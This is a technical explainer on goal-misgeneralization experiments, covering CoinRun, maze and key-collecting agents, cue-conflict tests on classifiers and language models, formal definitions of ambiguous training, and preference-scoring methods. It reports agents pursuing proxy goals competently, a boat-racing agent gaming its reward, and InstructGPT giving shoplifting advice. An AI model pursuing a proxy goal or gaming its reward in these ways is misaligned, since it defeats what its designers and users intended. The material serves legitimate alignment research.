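# Ambiguous training experiments: testing which goal an AI agent learns

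## Why one reward can teach more than one goal

An ambiguous training experiment tests which goal an artificial agent has learned from its training. Researchers design the training so that two or more goals would earn the agent the same reward, then place it in situations where those goals call for different actions and record what it does. The method is used mainly in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, but researchers have applied the same idea to image classifiers and language models. The practical worry is that a system may do everything its designers reward during training and still, in new circumstances, use its skills to pursue something they did not want.

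### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a two-dimensional platform game in which the player starts at the left edge of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to play it. The only reward was 10 points for touching the coin, which also ended the game. In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, and the network learned to get there reliably. The researchers then put the coin at random reachable places and had the same network play with no further training. It generally ignored the coin and went to the right-hand end of the level as competently as before. In selected videos from a repeat of the experiment, on a project page titled *Goal Misgeneralization*, the agent dodges the monsters,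 gets to the end without the coin, and eventually runs out of time with a reward of zero.

The agent's *observation* is what it receives at each moment, which in CoinRun is the pixels on the screen. Its *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions; in CoinRun the neural network is the policy. An *episode* is one attempt at one level. The *reward* is a number that the environment returns after each action, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total. Designers choose the rewards, and some environments give nonzero rewards more often than CoinRun does. In the mazes used in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), an agent gains 1 for reaching the right object, loses 0.1 for each move that doesn't reach it, and has at most 200 moves.

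The *training distribution* is the set of levels the agent meets in training and how often each kind appears. Langosco and colleagues used 100,000 computer-generated levels and 200 million time steps. Variety matters because an agent trained on too narrow a range of levels tends to memorize a sequence of moves, which fails as soon as anything changes. Such an agent has no goal for the experiment to identify.

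*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) treats a goal as a reward function, a rule that scores what happens. Saying that an agent has a goal then means that its behaviour looks well chosen to score highly under that rule. It doesn't imply that the agent represents the goal or wants anything. In CoinRun, "collect the coin" is the *intended goal*, the one the designer had in mind. "Get to the right-hand end" is a *proxy goal*, because pursuing it earns similar reward in training but leads to very different behaviour in some new situations. Both are *candidate goals*, since either would explain what the agent did to earn its reward.

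Training could not distinguish the two goals because the learning algorithm uses only the reward, which was the same for both. This is *ambiguous training*. Suppose a level takes 200 steps to cross. The CoinRun agents trained with a discount, which multiplies a reward by 0.999 for each step of delay, so an agent that seeks the coin earns 10 × 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 8.2. An agent that merely heads right runs into the coin after the same 200 steps and earns the same reward. A different level could separate the two goals. For example, if the coin were on a ledge halfway along, the coin-seeker would still collect it and the other agent would get nothing. If such a level appears during training, it is a *distinguishing episode*, in which pursuing one candidate goal earns less reward than pursuing the other. If the researchers hold it back until training is over, it serves as a *conflict test*.

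Better feedback on the same training episodes does not remove the difficulty. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for systems that answer questions. Even perfect feedback on an agent's behaviour in training cannot guarantee that it will report its beliefs honestly rather than give whatever answers its evaluators would accept.

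Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) replicated the CoinRun result in *Goal Misgeneralization*, using a different learning algorithm and ten *random seeds*. (A seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the network's starting weights.) Because an agent running right will sometimes hit a displaced coin by accident, they also made the coin invisible and measured the reward again over 1,000 episodes. The reward hardly changed, so the agents had evidently picked up only coins that happened to lie in their way. In a similar comparison by Langosco and colleagues, the agent missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy blind to it would have. It is therefore safer to say that the agent usually runs past the coin than that it does not see it. Running past a moved coin is also consistent with "move right", "reach the end of the level" and "go to the wall". To narrow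 this down, Langosco and colleagues tested the agent with an end wall that it could pass through. It kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it got there, which favours "move right" over "go to the wall".

### Failing competently

An agent scores zero whether it runs past the coin or is killed by an enemy in the opening seconds, so Langosco and colleagues counted two outcomes separately. They recorded a failure of capability if the agent died or got stuck without reaching either the coin or the end, and *goal misgeneralization* if it reached the end but missed the coin.

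Shah and colleagues show both failures in a single agent. The agent must visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world in an order it does not know beforehand, gaining reward for each correct visit and losing some for each wrong one. During training, an expert program that visited the spheres in the right order often accompanied the agent, which learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that took a wrong order, the agent skilfully avoided obstacles as it followed, and its penalties left it with a far worse score than an agent moving at random. Its observations included its past rewards, so it had evidence of its mistake throughout. A capable agent with the wrong goal can do a good deal of harm, whereas a broken one mostly does little, which is why misgeneralization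 is treated as a separate and more serious problem.

The two papers define the phenomenon differently. For Langosco and colleagues, an agent misgeneralizes when it earns low reward in a new environment because it goes on acting capably while appearing to optimize some other reward. They make "acting capably" precise by comparing two explanations of the path τ that the agent takes. The first supposes that the path comes from an agent pursuing some reward function R, and averages over all the candidates, weighting each by its prior probability η(R):

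P(τ | agent) = Σ P(τ | R) η(R)

The rival explanation models the policy as a "device", a fixed rule that maps observations to actions without a goal, and averages over such rules in the same way. A policy misgeneralizes if its test reward is low and the agent explanation gives its paths a higher probability, on average, than the device explanation does.

Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid. The formula gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path leading efficiently to the goal's old position came from an agent, and the same probability for a path to its true position. A path that mostly wandered at random scored 0.07. The formula thus separated competent from incompetent behavior, and the reward distinguished the two competent paths. Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful prior over goals is hard to write down and that the computation soon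 becomes unmanageable in larger environments. In CoinRun, they judge the agent by watching what it does.

Shah and colleagues wanted a definition of goal misgeneralization that would cover any learning system, whether or not it uses reinforcement learning. They drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which involves ascribing goals to a thing by treating it as if it had them. They count a model's behaviour as consistent with a goal if the model performs the corresponding task well without further tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the behaviour in the test is consistent with some other goal but not with the intended one, and the model is also capable of the intended one. They provisionally define "capable" to mean that the model would need only a little tuning to do the task well, compared with learning it from scratch.

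Without the extra condition, an agent that could not do the intended task but did something else fairly well would count as having the wrong goal. It is not obvious that the CoinRun agent meets this condition, although it can clearly run and dodge, and the displaced coin was within reach. A direct test would be to fine-tune the trained agent briefly and see whether it starts collecting coins. The closest evidence is that other agents learned to collect coins after encountering some randomly placed ones during training.

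Goal misgeneralization also differs from the better-known problem of a wrongly written reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising behaviour by AI systems, includes the usual example of that problem, a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The agent was rewarded for hitting targets along the course. It found a lagoon where it could circle and hit targets indefinitely, and scored about 20% above human players without finishing the race. The mistake was in the reward, by which the agent did very well. In CoinRun, the reward is correctly given only for coins, but the agent does badly by it because the difference between coins and level ends never mattered in the training levels.

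Outside toy environments, it can be hard to tell whether a model has misgeneralized or its reward favoured the bad behaviour. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, which still gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have trained mostly on innocent questions, where being informative and being harmless never conflict, and then misgeneralized. But the people comparing its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first, so the reward may have favoured this answer. Shah and colleagues leave the case undecided. In a game, the researcher writes the reward and builds the levels, and so knows which behaviour the reward favours.

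### Ambiguity by design

Deliberately ambiguous training is more useful for studying what besides reward shapes an agent's goal than for showing that the agent can learn the wrong one. If two candidate goals earn the same reward, the agent must learn one rather than the other because of something else in the learning process: the network's design, the learning algorithm, what the agent learned earlier, how conspicuous one feature is beside another, or chance. Machine learning researchers call the systematic influences among these the learner's *inductive biases*. Learning the wrong goal is not very surprising when nothing in the reward favoured the right one. It is also little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary practice, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge about their own examples, many of which they built to produce the failure.

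Psychologists have studied human biases in the same way for decades. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, borrow one of their designs. A learner sees green diamonds labelled "dax" and purple circles labelled "fep". Colour and shape are both *cues*, features of the observation from which the learner can work out the answer, and they predict the label equally well. The learner then sees a green circle. Both labels fit the earlier examples, so the choice shows which cue the learner favours. People tend to go by shape and say "fep".

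The full experiment has three steps. Researchers first train an agent in a setting where the same behavior satisfies every candidate goal. They then test it in a setting where the goals call for different behavior. Finally, they change one factor, keep everything else the same, and repeat the training and the test. The first two steps measure a *goal preference*, which is how often a capable agent acts on one candidate goal over another. The third step is needed to show what that preference depends on.

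Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, carried out all three on the language model RoBERTa, with rules for sorting sentences in place of goals. In one task, the model had to learn to identify a category of sentences. Every training sentence in the category had a main verb ending in "-ing" and had the word "the" before the word "a", while sentences outside it had neither feature. The model could therefore get full marks by learning either a grammar rule or a word-order rule. The test sentences reversed the word order, so the two rules gave opposite answers. The researchers varied how much text the model had been trained on beforehand, from one million words to about 30 billion.

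The researchers first used separate, unambiguous tasks to check that each model could learn each feature alone, because a model that cannot recognize the verb form cannot meaningfully prefer word order. They set aside those that failed. Models pretrained on little text could often learn the grammatical features but still relied on the superficial ones. Only the model pretrained on 30 billion words chose the grammatical features with some regularity. Much of what the extra text added was therefore a preference for grammatical features, since models could learn those features after far less pretraining.

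Warstadt and colleagues then replaced between 0.1% and 1% of the training sentences with ones that fitted only the grammatical rule. Unlike more pretraining, which changes the preferences the learner starts with but leaves the task ambiguous, these sentences provide evidence about the task itself. Varying their share measures how much evidence it takes to overcome an existing preference.

The same kind of experiment can be run on agents that act in simulated worlds. In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (2017), each new word always went with an object of one particular colour and one particular shape, and the agents differed in which words they had already learned. Agents that had learned eight colour words and no shape words took a new word to mean the colour. Agents that had learned eight of each did the same, which was less predictable. Brown and Young have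 since varied the training much more widely, using more than 100 different sequences of tasks and giving each agent the same 276 choices between pairs of objects. With that many training runs, they can also ask whether an agent's training history alone is enough to predict its choices.

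## Building training data that fits two goals

An ambiguous training experiment depends on the candidate goals tying for reward in its training levels. If one goal earns slightly more, training favours it, and the agent's later choice reveals little about what else influences which goal it learns. Researchers therefore need a definition of a tie that they can check, and they need to know what can break a tie.

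### Two definitions of a tie

Friedl and colleagues give the stricter definition, under the name *goal-environment ambiguity*. Suppose that developers can train an agent on a set S of distributions (collections of situations, each with its own probability), using a reward function U. Let Ũ be some other reward function. A policy is optimal for U on a distribution σ if no other policy has a higher expected reward there. The training environment is ambiguous between U and Ũ if both have the same set of optimal policies on every training distribution:

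argmax E_σ[U] = argmax E_σ[Ũ], for every σ in S

The condition requires U and Ũ to have exactly the same set of best policies, so sharing one best policy is not enough. The amounts of reward can differ, so the training would still be ambiguous if Ũ gave twice as much reward as U for the same behaviour.

Their example is an agent that learns to label pieces of code as correct or incorrect. A human engineer supplies the training labels and gets every one right, so "give the true label" and "give the label the engineer would give" have the same optimal policies in training. The two goals require different labels only for code whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer to catch.

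Lemma 1 in the same paper shows that training may output an agent that misgeneralizes, given two further assumptions. The first is that Ũ diverges substantially from U, which means that in some new situation every policy that is optimal for Ũ does very badly by U. The second is that training may output any capable agent, where "capable" means optimal for U on all the training distributions. The proof uses an agent that acts optimally for Ũ everywhere. On the training distributions, the same policies are optimal for Ũ and U, so this agent is capable and training may output it. In the new situation it still acts optimally for Ũ, and therefore does very badly by U.

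The lemma depends mainly on the assumption that training may output any capable agent. Friedl and colleagues call a training method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it might produce either. Such a method can still select for skill. If it stops only when an agent reaches some threshold of performance, it won't produce an agent that falls short, but agents pursuing U and Ũ would both reach the threshold. Real learning algorithms favor some agents over others, and developers who understood these biases well enough might be able to rule out the agent pursuing Ũ. The lemma therefore shows that training could produce the wrong goal, but experiments are needed to estimate how likely that is.

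Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a weaker, one-way condition and apply it to single levels. They call a level *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal:

optimal policies for the proxy ⊆ optimal policies for the intended goal

A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy is suboptimal for the intended goal. It is *C-distinguishing* if the return (total discounted reward) of some such policy under the intended goal is more than C below the best possible. The condition applies in only one direction because it is used to check whether training in a level ever penalizes an agent for pursuing the proxy, not whether it would penalize the opposite preference.

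A very small maze, a corridor with a mouse in the middle, shows the difference. The intended goal is to reach some cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the left-hand corner, two steps away. The cheese is to the right, behind a wall the mouse can't get around. Nothing the mouse does can earn the cheese reward, so every policy is optimal for the cheese goal, with a return of zero. Only walking straight to the left is optimal for the corner goal. Every policy that is optimal for the corner is therefore optimal for the cheese, which makes the level non-distinguishing. But Friedl and colleagues' condition fails because the two sets of optimal policies differ: standing still is optimal for the cheese and not for the corner.

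The difference doesn't affect Lemma 1, because the proof uses only the one-way part of the definition. It matters more when comparing two goals on equal terms, such as "go to the red thing" and "go to the cross", where neither is obviously the intended one. That comparison requires a level that is neutral in both directions.

The containment can also be reversed. If the wall is removed and the cheese is placed between the mouse and the corner, in a game that ends when the mouse takes the cheese, the mouse can never reach the corner. Every policy is then equally good for the corner goal, including one that avoids the cheese. The level therefore meets the definition of distinguishing, although a mouse that headed for the corner would run into the cheese and collect the full reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' full term is "possibly proxy-distinguishing" because the level penalizes some policies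 that are optimal for the proxy, but a particular agent's policy may not be one of them.

Unreachable cheese is fairly common in their mazes. They fill each square of a 13-by-13 grid with a wall with probability 25%, and don't check that a path to the cheese exists. About 18% of the levels with cheese in the corner are unsolvable, as are about 7% of those with cheese in a random place. These levels provide no evidence for either goal, so a designer who counts distinguishing levels by checking only whether the cheese has moved will slightly overcount them.

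### Three ways to make two goals agree

The most reliable way to make training data fit two goals is to combine both cues in one object. In Brown and Young's mazes, the goal in a given stage of training always has the same colour and shape, for example a red cross. If the red cross is the only object in the maze, an agent that reaches something red has also reached a cross. Each episode uses a new maze, but this holds for every layout. The researchers can pair any of three colours with any of four shapes, which gives 12 possible goal objects. They also trained some agents with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. This object has to be chosen carefully, because a red ring beside the red cross would make the two goals distinguishable, since an agent that seeks anything red can waste moves on the ring.

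*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to image classifiers. Its design can be pictured as a square table with colours down the side and shapes along the top, each numbered 1 to L. The training set contains only the pictures on the diagonal, where colour 1 goes with shape 1 and colour 2 with shape 2, and the label is the shared number. As with the green diamonds and purple circles, the cues always agree in training. The test also includes pictures from off the diagonal, where the cues conflict. A classifier that relies only on colour will be right every time if the researchers count colour as the correct answer, and 1/L of the time if they count shape. Adding dimensions to the table lets researchers test three or four cues at once.

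Two separate objects can also share a square. In Cheese on a Dish, an environment from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the intended goal is the cheese and the proxy is the dish. In non-distinguishing levels the two are in the same place, so any path to one also reaches the other, and the tie is again exact.

Another method is to keep an object in one place during training, as with the coin in CoinRun, so that the data fits both the goal of reaching the object and the goal of reaching that place. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to move a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese to random positions, the agent still went to the upper right corner instead of to the cheese.

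This tie is exact only while the object stays in the same place. Langosco and colleagues loosened it by placing the cheese at random within a region at the corner of the maze, and trained agents with region sizes from 1 to 16. Any region larger than one square produces some levels that distinguish the two goals. As the region grew, agents got better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but they still relied on its usual location until the region was quite large. An approximate tie can therefore be enough to produce the wrong goal, at least when the proxy is as simple as a fixed place.

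An agent might also score low on mazes with moved cheese because it gets lost. To rule this out in their own version, with the cheese in the top left corner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether the agents still reached the cheese when it was in the corner, and the agents did well. They also scored the agents on mazes with moved cheese as if the reward had been for reaching the corner, and these corner scores rose where the cheese scores fell.

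The remaining construction pairs a goal with a means to it that is nearly always worth having. In Keys and Chests, an agent moves through a maze, picks up keys and spends one key on each chest it opens. Only opening a chest earns a reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. Keys were scarce, so an agent that simply gathered them would come across plenty of chests to open. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, displayed in a corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to value keys partly because it encountered them more often than it opened chests.

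In Keys and Chests, the two goals are only approximately tied in training, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues state explicitly. They train with 3 keys and 10 chests and test with 10 keys and 3 chests. Even when keys are scarce, an agent that values them for their own sake will sometimes fetch a second key before opening a nearby chest. With a discount of 0.999 per step, a six-step detour lowers the value of that chest by about 0.6%, and the agent may recover some of the loss by opening the next chest sooner. Such a small difference provides little training signal. With 10 keys, collecting them all may take so long that the episode, capped at 128 steps, ends with chests unopened.

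The proxy goal is also harder to define. "Go to the corner" directly defines a reward function, whereas a liking for keys could mean any mixture of rewards for keys and chests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues resorted to counting the keys the agent carried. Their test levels have at most three chests, so an agent carrying more than three keys is probably overvaluing keys.

### A worked example

In one example, the mouse starts in the central square of an open 5-by-5 grid. The intended goal gives a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, which ends the episode. The proxy goal gives a reward of 1 for reaching the top left corner for the first time. If the shortest path to a target has d steps, the best possible return is γ^(d−1), where γ is the discount factor. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this formula for their mazes, with γ = 0.999.

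In the tied level, the cheese is in the top left corner, four steps from the mouse. The best policy for either goal earns 0.999³, or about 0.997. In the separated level, the cheese is in the bottom right corner, also four steps away.

| What the agent does | Tied level, either goal | Separated level, cheese goal | Separated level, corner goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the cheese | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0 |
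| Goes to the top left corner and stays there | 0.997 | 0 | 0.997 |
| Goes to the top left corner, then to the cheese | 0.997 | 0.989 | 0.997 |

In the tied level, all three descriptions fit the same four moves. In the separated level, the best policy for each goal earns nothing under the other, as long as the corner-seeker stays in the corner. But once it reaches the corner, nothing it does next affects its reward under the corner goal. If it then crosses the grid, it reaches the cheese on its twelfth step and earns 0.999¹¹, or about 0.989. It has then pursued the proxy perfectly and lost less than 1% of the intended reward.

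A level that seems to distinguish the two goals may therefore put very little pressure on the agent during training to learn one over the other, and in a test the total reward could make a corner-seeker look like a cheese-seeker. One remedy is to end the episode when the agent reaches either target, as Cheese on a Dish does, which makes the last row of the table impossible. Another is to penalize each step more heavily. Under Brown and Young's rewards of 1 for the goal and −0.1 for every other move, reaching the goal in four steps earns 0.7 and reaching it in twelve earns −0.1, before any discounting. The same detour then lowers the total reward by 0.8 instead of 0.008.

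### What can break a tie

Two goals may earn the same reward under the rules of the game but still appear differently in the agent's input. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found several such differences in another maze by Langosco and colleagues. In that maze, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem.

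Fused cues are always the same distance from the agent, but when they are separated, the agent may take whichever is closer or have to cross one to reach the other. The original maze had dead ends where one object could block the only route to the other, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek rewrote the maze generator to avoid dead ends. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compute the best return in each maze with the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, which finds the shortest distance between every pair of squares. A designer can run it for both targets to find levels that are unsolvable or favour one goal. In Keys and Chests, the order of collection matters, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare 21,600 possible sequences of keys and chests.

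An agent may step on an object by accident even in a maze without dead ends. Ramanauskas and Şimşek used an invisible object to estimate how often this happens, as Shah and colleagues did in CoinRun. The agent stepped on it about 20% of the time on its way to a yellow line.

The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels, then shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the agent. In the largest mazes, which have 25 squares on each side, this leaves each square only two or three pixels wide. Ramanauskas and Şimşek examined 100 levels and found that the shrinking erased the gem about 20% of the time and the red line about half the time, so the agent often had no line to choose. During training, an agent that cannot see its target half the time may also learn some other way to find it, such as following the left-hand wall, which then becomes another possible explanation of its behaviour.

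Researchers can check whether both objects are visible to the agent by viewing the image it receives at its true resolution and counting the pixels that belong to each object. Ramanauskas and Şimşek fixed the maze at 5 by 5 squares, which made both objects visible and cut a training run from about 40 GPU hours to 40 GPU minutes. They also found that the yellow gem and the yellow line were slightly different shades, and that the red line had a few yellow pixels on it. They redrew both objects in pure colours, with each of the red, green and blue values set to either 0 or 255.

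*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a toy task in which a network has to tell stars from moons. The moons are smaller, so a network could succeed by counting white pixels instead of using shape. Position also predicts the answer, and a standard network learned to rely on it. The designer can detect a size-based rule by randomly varying the objects' size in a test, where a network that counts pixels will fail but one that uses shape should still succeed. It is better to match the pixel counts before training, or to vary size in the training data too, so that size doesn't predict the answer.

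The maze game's background textures are not evenly balanced between red, green and blue, so an object may stand out more in one colour channel than in another. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found this imbalance by plotting how bright the textures were in each channel. Two tests, one with a red line and one with a green line, had given different results, but the results were much more alike when they replaced the textures with plain black. However, a yellow line on black is invisible in the blue channel. Grey makes the lines visible in all three channels, but many more of the agents trained on grey lost competence in the tests. No background seems to be neutral for every colour, so it is sensible to repeat the experiment on more than one.

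**Ease of learning.** Two goals can earn identical rewards and still differ in how quickly a network learns them. Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to be easier to learn in many cases, because they use simpler features or offer more frequent success. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately created such an imbalance in Cheese on a Dish, where the agent observes a stack of grids. One grid shows the position of the cheese and, in the main experiments, six identical grids show the position of the dish. The extra copies add no information and don't change the rewards. With a single dish grid, agents were fairly resistant to learning the wrong goal, even when few training levels distinguished the two goals. Adding copies made learning the wrong goal much more likely under ordinary training.

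A designer can train agents on each goal separately and compare how fast and how well they learn, as Warstadt and colleagues did with their sentence features. Scimeca and colleagues did something similar. Networks trained on the diagonal pictures nearly always settled on the same favoured cues, so to get networks that used a neglected cue, the researchers trained on the full table, labelled by that cue. This worked, which shows that the networks could learn the neglected cue but had not done so from the diagonal pictures.

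If one cue is easier to learn than the other, that difference is what a study of a network's natural leanings measures. It is a leak only when the study tests some other influence, such as earlier training. The designer should then swap the cues' roles across agents so that the easier cue does not always have the same one.

A designer can run these checks only for the cues they have listed, and the agent may have found another. Scimeca and colleagues trained classifiers on photographs of faces in which age, gender and ethnicity all predicted the label equally well. The classifiers were 100% accurate on new photographs of the same kind, but none of the three cues could fully account for that accuracy. This suggests that the classifiers were also using an unlabelled feature of the pictures.

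## Testing and scoring which goal an agent prefers

### A gem and a line

In CoinRun, one candidate goal was an object and the other was a direction. Langosco and colleagues also built a maze in which both goals depended on an object's appearance, so its position could not favour either goal. In training, the agent earned a reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line placed at random in each maze. An agent seeking yellow things would therefore make the same moves as one seeking lines. The test mazes instead contained a yellow gem and a red line, also placed at random. The agent went to the gem in 89% of the 102 episodes the researchers counted. This is goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines.

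The researchers excluded episodes in which the agent had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. In those mazes, an agent seeking the gem would touch the line first, and counting that as a choice of the line would understate its preference for the gem. The rule as stated doesn't exclude the reverse case, where the gem blocks the only route to the line and an agent seeking the line would touch the gem first. Those episodes apparently stayed in the count, though a symmetrical rule would exclude them too.

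The disappearing objects that Ramanauskas and Şimşek found are a bigger worry. Suppose the red line was invisible in half of the 102 episodes, and the agent took the gem in all 51 of those. Since 89% of 102 is about 91, it would have taken the gem in only 40 of the other 51, or 78%. The gem sometimes vanished too, which would have lowered the measured rate. The agent probably preferred the gem, but 89% is not a precise measure of how strongly.

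### What a score has to count

A percentage like this one is hard to interpret without a measure of the agent's capability. An agent moving at random in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's small mazes usually bumps into one of the two objects before the time limit, so it would show a preference of roughly 50%, as would a skilled agent that is indifferent between them. To distinguish the two, Ramanauskas and Şimşek plot each agent's preference against its mean episode length, which is about 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for a random one. They point out that the mean can mislead. An agent that does well in just over half the levels and gets stuck in the rest could have a mean of 200 steps and a median of 4.

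*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) accounts for capability in its score, which compares an agent's performance with what the agent could have achieved by fully using its measured abilities. A score of 0 means random performance, and 1 means full use. An agent that is bad at measuring blocks can therefore score 1 for building a mediocre tower, if that was the best it could do.

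Researchers also need to count the episodes in which the agent reaches neither object. Brown and Young record how often an agent reaches each object first and how often it reaches neither within 200 steps. Suppose one agent reaches A in 90 episodes out of 100 and B in 10, while another reaches A in 45, B in 5 and neither in 50. Both reached A in 90% of the episodes in which they reached an object, but the second agent may not be pursuing either object very much. In the yellow-line maze, the agent occasionally got stuck in a corner. If those episodes are among the roughly 11% that did not end at the gem, the agent chose the red line less often than that figure suggests.

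The objects' positions need balancing too. An agent that always goes to the nearer object will seem to prefer the gem if the gem is usually nearer. Random placement removes this bias on average. A stricter method is to run every maze twice, swapping the objects for the second run, so that this agent chooses the gem once and the line once. Swapping also balances the blocked routes, because each maze where the line blocks the gem is paired with one where the gem blocks the line.

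Finally, agents pick things up by accident, so the CoinRun tests include invisible coins. An agent's base rate is how often it captures an invisible coin, which is how often it should capture a visible one if it ignores coins altogether. Only a different rate for visible coins is evidence that the coin affects its behaviour.

The base rate for reaching a goal without pursuing it can be high. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a trained agent on 50,000 *CoinRun* levels with randomly placed coins, and it got the coin in 59.13% of them. A script that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got the coin in 55.50%. An agent they retrained to go for the coin got it in 71.70%, only about 16 percentage points more than the script.

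The gap of 3.63 points between the first agent and the script is probably too large to be chance, but it need not come from seeking coins. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the agent survived longer because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. The script neither seeks coins nor has the agent's skill, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Making the coin invisible gives a cleaner comparison because the same agent can play with a visible coin and with an invisible one.

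Accidents also limit how high a score can go. Ramanauskas and Şimşek treat 80% as a full preference, to allow for the 20% of episodes in which an agent steps on the other object by accident. If an agent aims for A in a share q of episodes and for B in the rest, it reaches A first in a share

0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q

An observed score of 68% therefore corresponds to an agent that aims for A 80% of the time. A score well above 80% suggests that the agent steers around the other object. Some agents trained to reach a red line seemed to do this when the alternative was a blue or green line, which they may have perceived as a wall.

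### From choices to scores

With more than two objects, researchers can also ask whether an agent's choices fit together. Brown and Young use the *Boltzmann model*, which gives each object a score s and predicts the choice between two objects from the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give 50%, and each extra point of difference multiplies the odds of choosing A by e, or about 2.7. The Elo system for rating chess players is the same model in other units:

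P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^−(V_A − V_B)/400)

Here a difference of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

Suppose an agent chooses a red cross (A) over a red ring (B) in 75% of episodes, odds of 3 to 1, and the red ring over a blue ring (C) in 67%, odds of 2 to 1. If C has an Elo score of 0, then B has about 120 and A about 311. The Boltzmann model multiplies the odds along the chain, so it predicts that the agent will choose A over C with odds of 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. If a test of A against C showed that the agent chose A only 60% of the time, the model would fit its preferences badly, even though they would still be in a consistent order.

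An *intransitive* agent's preferences have no consistent order. Suppose it chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each 75% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce this, since A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

| Choice | Consistent agent | Intransitive agent | Best fit to all its choices | Predicted from its other two pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 75% | 75% | 50% | 10% |
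| B over C | 67% | 75% | 50% | 10% |
| A over C | 86% | 25% | 50% | 90% |

The best fit gives all three objects the same score, which makes an agent with strong preferences look indifferent. Predicting each pair from the other two exposes the problem, because every prediction gets the favourite wrong. Brown and Young run this kind of check on each agent, fitting scores to three quarters of its choices and predicting the rest. Over 276 pairs per agent, the scores predicted the right favourite 89.7% of the time. They leave out pairs in which the two objects' shares of the choices differed by less than 10 percentage points, because the favourite in a near-tie is mostly luck.

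Near-ties can also create cycles. If an agent is indifferent among three objects, chance decides the apparent favourite in each of the three pairs. Two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so an indifferent agent has a one in four chance of looking intransitive. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found an agent that slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, and they attributed this to chance.

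Accidental pick-ups distort the fit in another way. Suppose they prevent any measured preference from exceeding 80%. An agent might then choose A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. From these results, the model would predict that the agent chooses A over C 94% of the time, but the test could never record more than 80%. A poor fit may therefore come from the maze rather than the agent.

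Brown and Young also treat "no goal" as a competitor, with its score fixed at zero. If an agent reaches A in 60% of episodes, B in 20% and neither in 20%, they convert the result into three comparisons: A beats B 75% of the time, A beats "no goal" 75% of the time, and B ties with "no goal". An object's score then reflects both how often the agent pursues it at all and how it compares with other objects.

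### Agents and devices

These scores use only which object the agent reached, but its path is evidence too. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, introduced the test that Langosco and colleagues adapted for their definition of goal misgeneralization, which compares agent and device explanations of the whole path. If both explanations are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

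P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ))

where p_agt and p_dev are the probabilities that the agent and device explanations give the path τ.

To find p_agt, the researchers work out the best moves for each candidate goal at every position. They assume that an agent with that goal takes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. Since they don't know ε, they average over all its values from 0 to 1. Suppose each step has four possible moves and exactly one is best. A nine-step path that always takes the best move gets a probability of 1/10. If one of the nine moves is wrong, the probability falls to 1/270. Finally, they average over the candidate goals.

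In this test, a device is a rule that chooses its next move using only its last move and the kind of square in front of it. Orseau and colleagues simulated one object that ran in circles and another that turned whenever it met a wall, and the test classed both as devices. It classed another object as an agent even though it took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, because the goal still explained its path better than any such rule did.

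For Langosco and colleagues' scripted gridworld paths, the table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Path | As an agent | As a device |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 |
| Wanders at random, unless it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 |

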